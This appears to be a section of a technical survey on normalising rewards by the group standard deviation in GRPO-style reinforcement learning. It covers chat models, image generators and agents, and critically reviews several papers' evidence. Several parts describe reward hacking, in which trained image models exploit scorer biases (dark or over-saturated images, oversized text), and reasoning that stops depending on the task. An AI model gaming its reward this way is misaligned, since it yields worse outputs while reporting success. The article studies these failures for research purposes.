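Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer for a verifier to check against, so the reward usually comes from a learned reward model, whose score can be any real number. Two responses' scores can therefore differ by an arbitrarily small amount, and a nonzero group standard deviation no longer has the lower limit it has with 0/1 rewards.

### What a score gap means

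Developers typically train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the response that a person or an AI judge preferred. The *Bradley-Terry model* connects scores to these labels. If responses A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}},$$

and training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. A gap of 0.02 gives A a 50.5% chance of winning the comparison, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The first is so close to a coin toss that it would take about 10,000 comparisons to bring the standard error of the win rate down to half a percentage point, the size of the difference itself.

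Group normalisation can give a small reward gap the same advantage as a large one. If seven of eight responses tie, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it scores 0.02 or 2 higher. If we subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, its advantage would be 0.0175 in the first case and 1.75 in the second.

There is still a case for normalising. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged. Preference data therefore leave a shift per prompt undetermined, and a reward model may score all answers to one question near 5 and all answers to another near −1. Scores do vary much more between prompts than within them, at least in one set of measurements. In their work on outliers, Li and colleagues recorded the scores that the reward model InternLM2-1.8B-Reward gave to maths solutions.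 The standard deviation was 1.165 over all the scores but typically only about 0.165 within a group. (Part of the difference may be real, since a model solves some problems better than others.)

Subtracting the group mean already removes the shift, so the division has to be justified by an argument about scale instead. Bradley-Terry scores have a scale, since doubling a gap of 2 raises the predicted preference from 88% to 98%, but it may not mean the same thing for every prompt. If annotators agree less often about poems than about code, even when the differences in quality are equally large, the fitted gaps for poems will be smaller. A reward model may also compress its scores on kinds of prompt that were rare in its training data. Dividing by the group's spread would correct for both.

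*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes a similar case for rewards based on a *rubric*, a list of criteria on which a program or an AI judge scores each response. One criterion is edit-distance similarity, which measures how few changes would turn the response into a reference text. A response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. The gap is small but exact, so enlarging it adds no noise. The paper also warns that when every response in a group fails an essential criterion, normalising within the group could raise the least bad response to full credit.

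Scores from a learned reward model are not exact in this way. If the model gives poems a narrow range of scores because it saw few of them in training, its errors on poems probably don't shrink in proportion, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then enlarges the errors along with the gaps between scores.

### Training chat models without the division

The most direct test is an ablation in the DARLING paper, where Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the quality of eight responses per prompt. They trained with and without the division for three rewards: the quality score alone, that score multiplied by how unusual a response's four-word sequences are within its group, and that score multiplied by DARLING's measure of how much the response differs in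 meaning from the others in its group.

AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard report how often a judge, here GPT-4o, prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column counts semantically distinct answers on NoveltyBench. Each cell gives the result with the division, then without it:

| Reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, uncorrected (%) | ArenaHard creative writing (%) | Distinct answers |
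|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.74 → 52.57 | 57.01 → 61.18 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × four-word diversity | 48.48 → 53.82 | 57.76 → 66.46 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × diversity of meaning | 51.64 → 55.15 | 62.17 → 65.34 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eleven of the twelve results. The exception was a fall from 69.7 to 68.8 on ArenaHard, well within the benchmark's error margins of roughly 3 to 4 points either way. Even for the 7-point gain on the same benchmark, the two scores' margins just overlap. The margins also don't include variation between training runs, because Li and colleagues trained only one model per method.

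The consistent pattern suggests that the division did some harm here, though the reason is less clear. Li and colleagues attribute the harm to noise in closely spaced scores, but they did not measure Athene's noise, for instance by asking people to compare responses that it scored almost equally. The results would also make sense if Athene's scores were perfectly accurate. A small gap would then mean that it hardly matters which response the model learns to prefer, and the division would give such prompts too much weight in the update. Their maths experiments, where the division made little difference, don't show which explanation is right, because 0/1 rewards largely avoid both problems.

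The balance with the KL penalty also changed, since the paper lists a single learning rate and a single KL coefficient (0.001) for this training. A run with batch scaling would have helped separate this effect from the change in the prompts' relative weights.

The two diversity rewards multiply the quality score by a diversity factor, so the undetermined shift in the score no longer cancels. Suppose two responses have equal quality scores and diversity factors of 6/7 and 1. If both score 5, their rewards are 4.29 and 5, a gap of 0.71. If the reward model had scored both at 0.5, the gap would be only 0.07, and at −5 the less diverse response would get the higher reward. If raw scores enter the product, as the formula has it, then without the division the size of a prompt's update depends partly on this arbitrary level. The quality-only row is therefore the cleanest test of the division.

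### How noisy are AI judges?

Part of the noise is easy to measure by scoring the same responses several times. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, using a reward that combines up to three scores between 0 and 1. An AI judge gives each response two scores, one against a rubric for that prompt and one overall. If the prompt has requirements that code can check, such as a word limit, the third score is the share of those checks that the response passes.

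They took 100 prompts with sixteen responses each and scored every group ten times. A response's advantage changed sign in 18.6% of cases with the judge alone and in 11.8% with the code checks included. Dividing by the standard deviation never changes a sign, so these rates apply with or without it.

The rates give a rough estimate of the noise if they count disagreements between two scorings of the same response and if signal and noise are normally distributed. If the two scorings have correlation $\rho$, their advantages have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. A rate of 18.6% corresponds to $\rho = 0.83$, so noise would account for about 17% of the reward variance within a group. The code checks would reduce that to about 7%. At 17%, the signal's standard deviation is still 2.2 times that of the noise. If the noise stayed constant while the responses became more alike,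 the two standard deviations would be equal once the signal's had fallen by 55%.

This covers only the judge's inconsistency, not errors it repeats every time, such as a preference for long answers. Weng and colleagues also chose prompts on which the responses passed different checks, so near-ties are probably more common in ordinary training than in this sample.

They also tested division by the standard deviation. Their own method instead subtracts the group's mean reward and multiplies the result by 6, which is the same as dividing by a fixed standard deviation of 1/6. In their example, the best and worst responses get advantages of +3 and −3 when the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, but only +0.3 and −0.3 when the rewards are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation would give ±1.22 in both cases.

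In a diagnostic comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two versions learned at about the same rate at first, but the version with the fixed factor later scored higher on both training reward and IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. That timing fits the noise explanation, because Weng and colleagues report that responses to the same prompt become closer in overall quality as training goes on. However, they show only one run of each version, as smoothed curves. With the fixed factor, the KL penalty also gains weight relative to the reward as the spread falls, which could by itself stabilise the later part of the run.

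Group normalisation can also help when scores are noisier on some prompts than on others. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) considers AI judges that must weigh several parties' interests. These judges can give the same answer different scores when only its presentation changes, and the paper argues that the resulting noise is greatest where the parties differ most. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on one and 0.3 on the other. If advantages are computed by subtracting only the group mean, the batch's squared signal is 0.22 times its squared noise. Group normalisation raises this ratio to 1.2, because the noise inflates the second group's divisor and so reduces that group's weight.

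Some of a judge's small distinctions are useful even when training magnifies them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per question. An AI judge gave each rubric criterion either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings can separate responses that true/false verdicts would leave tied. In a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, one extra point on one criterion adds 0.01 to the reward. If the other seven responses tie, that is enough to give the higher-scoring response a full-size advantage. In their recommender study, Li and colleagues point out that when gaps this small are comparable to the noise, the noise determines the advantage's sign.

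Ratings nevertheless gave better results than true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. They did better in seven of eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and in three of eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings that Zhang and colleagues checked, so better judgement can't explain the gains. Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties. However, many of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without the division.

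A trainer can also restrict the division to scores that seem trustworthy. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) normalises each rubric criterion separately, but only if the criterion's reliability is at least 0.8 and its standard deviation within the group exceeds 5% of its score range. Otherwise the criterion contributes nothing for that group. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation must exceed 0.5. If one of eight responses scores one point above seven equal ones, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the criterion contributes nothing. If it scores two points above them, the standard deviation is 0.66 and the response gets the full advantage of 2.65. The advantage still jumps from zero to full size, but at a larger gap between scores, which is less likely to be noise. The method also caps each advantage at ±5, a limit that no advantage can reach with eight responses.

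### One extreme score

A learned reward model can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving one response a score far from all the others. In the earlier example of rewards 0, 1, 2 and 100, the outlier gave the first three responses nearly equal advantages. Leaving out the division would restore the gaps between them, but the mean-only advantages would be −25.75, −24.75, −23.75 and 74.25, and this one group could outweigh the rest of the batch. The division caps every advantage, which helps when scores have no upper limit.

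Li and colleagues try to keep both the cap and the gaps with a method called RoVR-GSPO. It builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights and clips whole responses instead of single tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward part of the method first replaces the group mean with a centre $\theta$ that outliers can hardly move. In its simplest form, $\theta$ solves

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i-\theta}{\sqrt{1+(r_i-\theta)^2}} = 0.$$

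Each term lies between −1 and 1, so a reward of 100 pulls on the centre barely harder than a reward of 10. For the example group, $\theta$ is 1.61, compared with a mean of 25.75. (The full method can also split the group into blocks, find a centre for each and combine them.) The next step compresses each deviation $u_i = r_i - \theta$ and divides by the root mean square of the results:

$$z_i = \frac{u_i}{\sqrt{1+(u_i/\kappa)^2}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2 + \frac1G\sum_j z_j^2}}.$$

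With $\kappa = 1$ and $s_{\min} = 0.001$, the values Li and colleagues use, the example's advantages become −1.17, −0.71, 0.50 and 1.37. The gap between the responses that earned 0 and 2 is now 1.67, almost as large as the 1.79 when the fourth reward was 3.

Most of the protection against outliers comes from the compression, as a test on saved InternLM2 scores shows. Li and colleagues took 5,000 groups of sixteen scores and shifted one score in each group by up to sixteen times the overall standard deviation. At the largest shift, ordinary normalisation kept 3.6% of the contrast between the untouched responses. A robust centre without compression kept 3.5%, because the outlier still inflated the divisor. The full reward part, which includes compression, kept 52%. These outliers are severe, since even a shift of four overall standard deviations is 28 times the typical spread within a group.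 The test doesn't measure how often a reward model makes errors of that size.

The method does little to shrink advantages when rewards are nearly tied. For rewards from 0.500 to 0.503, the same formula gives advantages of ±1.00 and ±0.33, about three quarters of what ordinary normalisation gives.

After training on maths problems with InternLM2 as the reward model, RoVR-GSPO's average accuracy over five benchmarks was 3.97 points higher than GSPO's for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.96 points higher for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Each figure averages three runs. Most of the gain seems to depend on the method's second part, which limits how much a few unusual tokens can change the weight of a whole response. On the Qwen model, the reward part alone raised accuracy by 1.00 point and the token part alone by 2.20 points.

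Even that one-point gain is uncertain. The reward part left AMC23 unchanged and lowered accuracy on Minerva-Math from 15.81% to 15.18%. Two thirds of its average gain came from AIME 2025, where a 3.33-point improvement is one more correct answer out of thirty. With a rule-based verifier, whose bounded rewards can't contain extreme outliers, the whole method still gained 2.08 points on the Qwen model. This also suggests that much of the benefit does not come from handling outlying scores.

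Li and colleagues did not train on chat prompts. Their closest task was summarising government reports, with one run per method. RoVR-GSPO raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, from 0.309 to 0.333 on the Qwen model and from 0.552 to 0.553 on OLMo.

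## Generated images with nearly equal scores

Image generators such as FLUX.1-dev turn random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps, which are normally deterministic. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which adapt GRPO to images, add fresh noise at each step so that the step has a probability that training can raise or lower. A reward model scores only the finished image, and every step that led to it gets the same advantage.

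Images generated for the same prompt often look alike and earn similar scores. When text responses are nearly identical, their gradients mostly cancel, but the gradients of similar images cancel less. The gradient of each sampling step depends on the noise added at that step, which the sampler draws separately for each image, so two images that look the same can still have gradients that point in different directions.

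### The illusory advantage

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame close scores for *reward hacking*, in which training raises the score while the images get worse. They argue that the reward model gives the images in a group nearly equal scores, and that dividing by the small standard deviation turns trivial gaps into an "illusory advantage". The image model then learns the reward model's quirks. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, lists visual artefacts and over-saturated colours among the usual signs of reward hacking late in training.

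They support this with a short derivation. Write $\Delta r_i = r_i - \mu$ for an image's deviation from the group mean, and $\rho_t^i$ for the probability of step $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the image. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, and treating $\sigma$ as a constant for the group, they obtain

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i}\frac1T\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_t^i\,\Delta r_i\big)\right]$$

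and conclude that the length of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma$. That would be true if the deviations kept their size while $\sigma$ shrank, but they shrink in proportion to it, so a tightly clustered group gets an update as large as a widely spread one, not a larger one. The factor $1/\sigma$ only describes how much larger the update is than it would be with mean-only advantages.

The experimental evidence comes from training FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on two scorers. With UnifiedReward, scores rose steadily while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, which predicts human preferences, scores also kept rising, but image quality collapsed around step 160 and the colours became severely over-saturated.

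Wang and colleagues note that HPSv2, the scorer that failed earlier, also has the smaller variance within groups. The raw variance can't explain the earlier failure, though, because the two scorers use different scales and group normalisation cancels differences of scale. UnifiedReward's averages in Wang and colleagues' results are slightly above 3, whereas the HPSv2 scores in examples from *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lie between 0.22 and 0.34. The proportion of each scorer's variance that is noise could matter instead.

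Random noise is also unlikely to cause a steady drift towards dark images. As with verifier errors on maths problems, random mistakes mostly average out, while the effects of a consistent scoring bias towards dark images accumulate. The division could still make the drift worse, because when eight images are equally good, their scores may differ mainly because of brightness, and the division gives that group as much weight as one with real differences in quality.

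### Win rates as rewards

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A judge model looks at every pair of images in the group and picks the better one, and each image's reward is its *win rate*,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge prefers image } i \text{ to image } j].$$

The method then normalises the win rates within the group exactly as GRPO normalises scores.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with eight images each, using UnifiedReward-Think as the judge. They tested the results on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts with specific requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether the image meets each requirement. GenEval, an older benchmark, checks properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. CLIP, which appears in one of the training rewards, measures how well an image matches its prompt.

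| Training reward | UniGenBench overall | Text in images | Logical reasoning | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 32.18 | 30.91 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 31.32 | 28.18 | 59.31 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP scores | 61.81 | 33.07 | 31.01 | 64.85 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 34.44 | 32.05 | 67.28 |
| Pairwise judge's win rates | 69.46 | 47.13 | 44.09 | 70.53 |

Compared with training on UnifiedReward scores, the win rates gained 5.84 points overall, 12.69 on text and 12.04 on logical reasoning.

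This comparison changes both the form of the reward and the model that supplies it. An ablation separates the two by computing win rates from UnifiedReward's own scores, so that the higher-scoring image in each pair wins. That version reached 64.32 on UniGenBench and 68.13 on GenEval. Changing the form of the reward therefore accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench (12%) and about a quarter of the gain on GenEval. The rest came from switching to a judge model that takes two images together and reasons about them before choosing.

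Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the relative comparison the key stabilising factor, because most of the darkening disappeared when they converted the scores to win rates. UniGenBench mainly tests whether an image follows its prompt, so it could miss a change in style like this. The evidence for the stabilising effect is therefore mostly visual, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

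There is little reason to expect win rates to remove an illusory advantage. If the judge ranks eight images consistently and without ties, the win rates are always $0, \tfrac17, \ldots, 1$. Their standard deviation is 0.327, so the normalised advantages are ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53, however close the images are in quality. For four images with evenly spaced scores from 0.500 to 0.503, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These give advantages of ±0.45 and ±1.34, exactly the same as the original scores.

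Wang and colleagues argue that the larger variance of win rates suppresses the amplification, but the method divides that variance out again.

Win rates change the advantages when the scores are unevenly spaced, and can magnify near-ties. Suppose four images score 3.000, 3.001, 3.002 and 3.500. Ordinary normalisation gives the first three advantages of about −0.58, −0.58 and −0.57, and the fourth 1.73. Win rates give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the gap between the first and third images grows from 0.01 to 1.79. Win rates also limit the effect of a single extreme score. With a strict ranking of eight images, the largest possible advantage is 1.53, compared with 2.65 under ordinary normalisation. This limit might explain part of the small gain from the converted scores.

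A judge that can't tell the images apart might also choose inconsistently. If every comparison among eight images were a coin toss, the win rates would have a root-mean-square spread of 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a strict ranking. With mean-only advantages, the coin-toss group's advantages would therefore be 42% smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference.

Most of the gain must therefore come from more reliable comparisons. Wang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that it is easier to say which of two similar images is better than to give each a well-calibrated score. The large improvements on text and logical reasoning fit this explanation, because a judge that compares two images directly may notice a misspelt word or a missing object that barely changes the score of an image rated on its own.

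They also simulated an unreliable judge by reversing each comparison with 10% probability. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result with UnifiedReward scores. In a strictly ranked group of eight, these reversals would account for about 16% of the variance in win rates, so the method tolerates a fair amount of random noise. But random reversals favour no particular style, so the test doesn't show how the method would respond to a judge that always prefers dark images.

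The extra comparisons make the rewards slower to compute. In groups of eight, computing them took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and in groups of sixteen it took 22 seconds instead of 5. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) object to this slowdown and to the need for a preference-based reward model.

### The division or the scorer

Reward hacking also occurs without group normalisation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it in earlier methods that subtract the same constant from every reward. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require dividing by a small standard deviation, although doing so could still make it worse.

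Image quality can also fall when the reward doesn't come from a learned model of human preferences. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, examined Flow-GRPO with a reward for text that a character-recognition program can read. The model learned to make the text very large and the rest of the image unnatural. The researchers asked people to choose the best-looking image among the outputs of four models. The original FLUX.1-dev won 33.1% of the time, a Flow-GRPO model with a text score of 0.87 won 17.9%, and one trained further to 0.95 won 8.1%. This reward can differ widely between a readable word and an unreadable one, so the decline is hard to attribute to nearly equal scores alone.

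Hong and colleagues give more direct evidence against the scorers. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, each with one clean image and one with a visible flaw, such as a distorted object. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, hardly better than chance. Of the eight existing scorers they tested, ImageReward was the most accurate, at 68%, while one that rates aesthetic quality was right in only 42% of pairs.

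HPSv2 scored the flawed image higher in all four of the paper's example pairs, by margins from 0.0015 to 0.062. If each pair were a training group, normalisation would give the flawed image an advantage of +1 and the clean one −1, whatever the margin. Subtracting only the mean would give the smallest error much less weight than the largest, but would still favour the flawed image in every pair.

Adding a second reward that penalises visible flaws to HPSv2 raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 on a small model, Janus-Pro-1B, but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. Improving the reward thus helped with a problem that changing the divisor could at best have slowed.

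The scores in the Pref-GRPO experiments also fit poorly with the idea that the division made the model over-optimise its reward. The model trained on UnifiedReward averaged 3.14 on that score, while the one trained on the judge's win rates averaged 3.26 without training on it. Over-optimisation would normally give the model trained on UnifiedReward the higher score. The model trained on HPSv2 produced over-saturated images, yet it scored higher than the original model on all three quality measures not used in training. Either those measures also reward strong colours, as HPSv2 does, or the tested version predates the collapse. In both cases, higher scores on these measures can't show that a method has avoided reward hacking.

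A better test would keep the scorer fixed and compare division by the group's standard deviation, batch scaling and no division, each with a suitable learning rate. The Pref-GRPO experiments don't include this comparison. He and colleagues report that removing the standard deviation helps reduce reward hacking in image generators, which is some evidence that the division contributes to it. The ablation by Li and colleagues provides similar evidence for chat answers.

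GARDO's main method deals with the scorer's bias instead. It ranks each image in the batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, then applies the KL penalty to images that rank much higher under the training reward than under the others. He et al. found that penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

The division also matters less if scores are equally clustered in every group, because batch scaling would then have the same effect. It favours noise over signal only if some prompts have much less spread than others but not correspondingly less noise. Even with equal clustering, the division weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, which could let the model drift further from its starting point.

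### Giving large gaps more weight

In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem but change the advantage instead of the reward. In their example, CLIP scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, though the gaps in the second group are more likely to be noise.

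Their first proposition describes this as a biased estimate. They divide the possible rewards into intervals, where interval $j$ has true probability $p_j$, the image's reward is $r_j$, the average reward is $\eta_j$ and the expected group standard deviation is $\sigma_j$. For large groups, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A] \approx \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_j \frac{p_j(r_j-\eta_j)}{\sigma_j+\varepsilon},$$

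whereas the true advantage is $\sum_j p_j(r_j-\eta_j)$. If the standard deviations are small, the estimate is much too large, and they link this overestimation to reward hacking.

However, whether dividing by the standard deviation overestimates the advantages depends on the units of the scores. The narrower CLIP group has a standard deviation of 0.00112, so the division enlarges its advantages about 890 times. If the scorer multiplied all its scores by 1,000, the division would shrink them slightly. The harmful part of the bias is the variation in $1/\sigma_j$ between groups.

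Sun and colleagues next consider dropping the divisor, but only in theory. They look for the small change in the policy that most increases the expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi_0$. The solution is

$$\delta\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,A(x,y),$$

so an image with a tenth of the advantage gets a tenth of the relative change in probability. They argue that this still gives noisy small advantages too much influence. By weakening the penalty for images with large advantages, they arrive at

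$$A_i = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the advantages in the narrow CLIP group would be 100 times smaller than those in the wide one. With mean subtraction alone, they would be 10 times smaller, and with group normalisation they would be the same size. The method, called SLAS, then divides by a batch-wide standard deviation to keep the overall scale stable. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses batch scaling, applying it separately to three kinds of reward before combining them.

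The extra power helps only if large gaps are more reliable than small ones. That assumption is reasonable when the errors are random noise of a fixed size, but a biased scorer can be wrong by a wide margin. In the example pair where HPSv2 scored the flawed image 0.062 higher, SLAS would give the mistake more weight relative to smaller gaps.

Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, which normalises within groups, using a combination of HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores as the reward:

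| Model and test | Original model | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

SLAS outperformed DanceGRPO in all four tests, but it still scored below the original model on long prompts. Sun and colleagues attribute that drop to training mostly on short prompts. On FLUX.1-dev, SLAS also reached higher HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores during training, so weaker reward optimisation does not explain its better images.

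The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the group's standard deviation, because SLAS also adds the power and the batch scaling, and no run used mean-only advantages. The fall from 0.66 to 0.54 on GenEval is the strongest sign of harm under group normalisation. But in the Pref-GRPO experiments, Flow-GRPO trained the same model on similar HPSv2 and CLIP rewards, also with group normalisation, and its GenEval score rose from 62.92 to 64.85.

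## Agents whose runs earn almost the same reward

In each turn, a language-model agent reads the state of a game or a web page, writes some reasoning, acts, and reads the result. One response is a complete run of these turns, and runs on the same task often earn nearly the same reward because they all fail or all succeed. *RAGEN* (2025) described an "Echo Trap" in such training, in which rewards stop varying and gradients spike. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) links low reward variance to a less visible failure.

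### Reasoning that ignores the task

*Template collapse* is a form of reasoning collapse in which the agent's reasoning still varies from run to run but no longer depends on the task. In a box-pushing puzzle, for example, the agent might write that it will approach the box and push it to the target whatever the layout, changing only the wording each time.

Trainers often monitor reasoning through its entropy, a measure of how varied it is. If $X$ is the task and $Z$ the reasoning, entropy splits into two parts:

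$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

Monitoring usually tracks the conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$, which measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies among runs on the same task $X$. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the task, and it can fall to zero while $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high.

Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information between prompts and reasoning by computing the model's probability for each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. They then count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, template reasoning that didn't depend on the prompt would give an accuracy of 1.56%. In training without their remedy, this accuracy fell before the success rate did. Across runs with different settings, one estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11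 to −0.14 for entropy. This correlation is modest, and in one comparison the estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20 while success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%.

Wang and colleagues' main explanation applies to mean-only advantages, for which the task gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't shrink with the reward variance, so they dominate the update on low-variance prompts and push the reasoning on every task in the same way. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew from one group to the next, while the gradient of the penalty and bonus stayed flat.

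This explanation doesn't apply to GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the task gradient on low-variance prompts and so reduces the penalty's relative weight there. For GRPO, the paper makes a separate argument about noise.

### The error bound after normalisation

Proposition N.1 concerns the error in the gradient for one prompt $x$. It assumes that each reward is the response's average reward plus noise with mean zero and variance $\tau^2(x)$, the same for every response to the prompt. Then

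$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2(x)}{\mathrm{RV}(x)}\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2.$$

- $G$ is the number of independently sampled responses.
- $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the gradient of one response's log-probability, and $\|s\|$ is its length.
- $\hat g$ is the average of the normalised advantage times $s$ over the $G$ responses, and $g$ is its expected value.
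- $\mathrm{RV}(x)$ is the variance of the reward over all responses the model might give to $x$, including the noise.

The bound comes from considering only the noise in the rewards. After normalisation, the noise in one response's reward adds a term to the gradient whose average squared length is $\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2/\mathrm{RV}$. Averaging over $G$ independent responses divides this by $G$, and randomness in which responses the model produces can only add to the error. The proof uses the prompt's exact mean and standard deviation, whereas GRPO estimates both from the group.

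Suppose $G = 16$, the noise variance is 0.001 and $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2 = 1$. With a reward variance of 0.25, the bound is 0.00025. If the reward variance drops to 0.0025, the bound rises a hundredfold, to 0.025.

The bound cannot keep rising, because $\mathrm{RV}$ includes the noise. This makes $\tau^2/\mathrm{RV}$ the noise's share of the reward variance, which never exceeds 1. In this example, the bound reaches its maximum of 1/16, or 0.0625, when the rewards contain only noise.

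The division scales the prompt's squared signal by the same factor, $1/\mathrm{RV}$, so the harm again comes from how prompts are combined. If a batch contains one prompt of each kind, mean-only advantages give both the same minimum error, 0.0000625, so the weak prompt contributes half of the total error. After normalisation, it contributes 99%.

The proposition also gives little information about most of the paper's own experiments. In a deterministic puzzle with a rule-based reward, the same complete run always earns the same reward, so $\tau^2$ and the bound are both zero. Six of the paper's seven environments are deterministic. The exception is FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice and sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose.

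### Selecting prompts by reward variance

The proposed remedy, SNR-Aware Filtering (SNR is signal-to-noise ratio), drops low-variance prompts before each update. The trainer ranks the groups by reward variance and keeps the fewest top-ranked groups that together hold at least 90% of the batch's total variance. If eight groups have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, it keeps only the first two. In one experiment on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the filter kept 3.2 of 8 groups on average.

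Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 updates, with eight prompts and sixteen runs per prompt in each. MetaMathQA consists of maths problems, and Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The table gives peak success rates in per cent, without and then with the filter:

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
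| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 | 6.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 | 2.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 | 0.8 |

(The paper gives GRPO's average gain as 3.7, but its four results average 2.35.)

These results give little support to the idea that dividing by a group's standard deviation was the main problem. The filter helped GRPO more than Dr. GRPO, as it should if it worked mainly by undoing the division's effect, but it helped PPO most, and PPO doesn't use this division. Without the filter, Dr. GRPO did no better than GRPO on Sokoban and far worse on FrozenLake. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, which may have affected the results too.

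The filter's benefit on Sokoban looks real. In the paper's PPO comparisons with eight groups of sixteen runs, the same model reached 12.9% to 17% without the filter and 23.6% to 38% with it. Results varied between experiments, but the filter added at least eight points in each. It also shortened training steps by 26% to 41%, because fewer runs entered the gradient calculation. Average gains with PPO on models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters were 4.1 to 6.9 points.

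Part of the filter's gain may make up for an inefficient use of runs. On Sokoban, with eight groups of sixteen runs, the model reached 15.6% without the filter and 23.6% with it. It also reached 23.6% with no groups and no filter when each of the 128 runs used a different prompt. With 32 groups of four, it reached 24.2% without the filter, and the filter added only 3.2 points.

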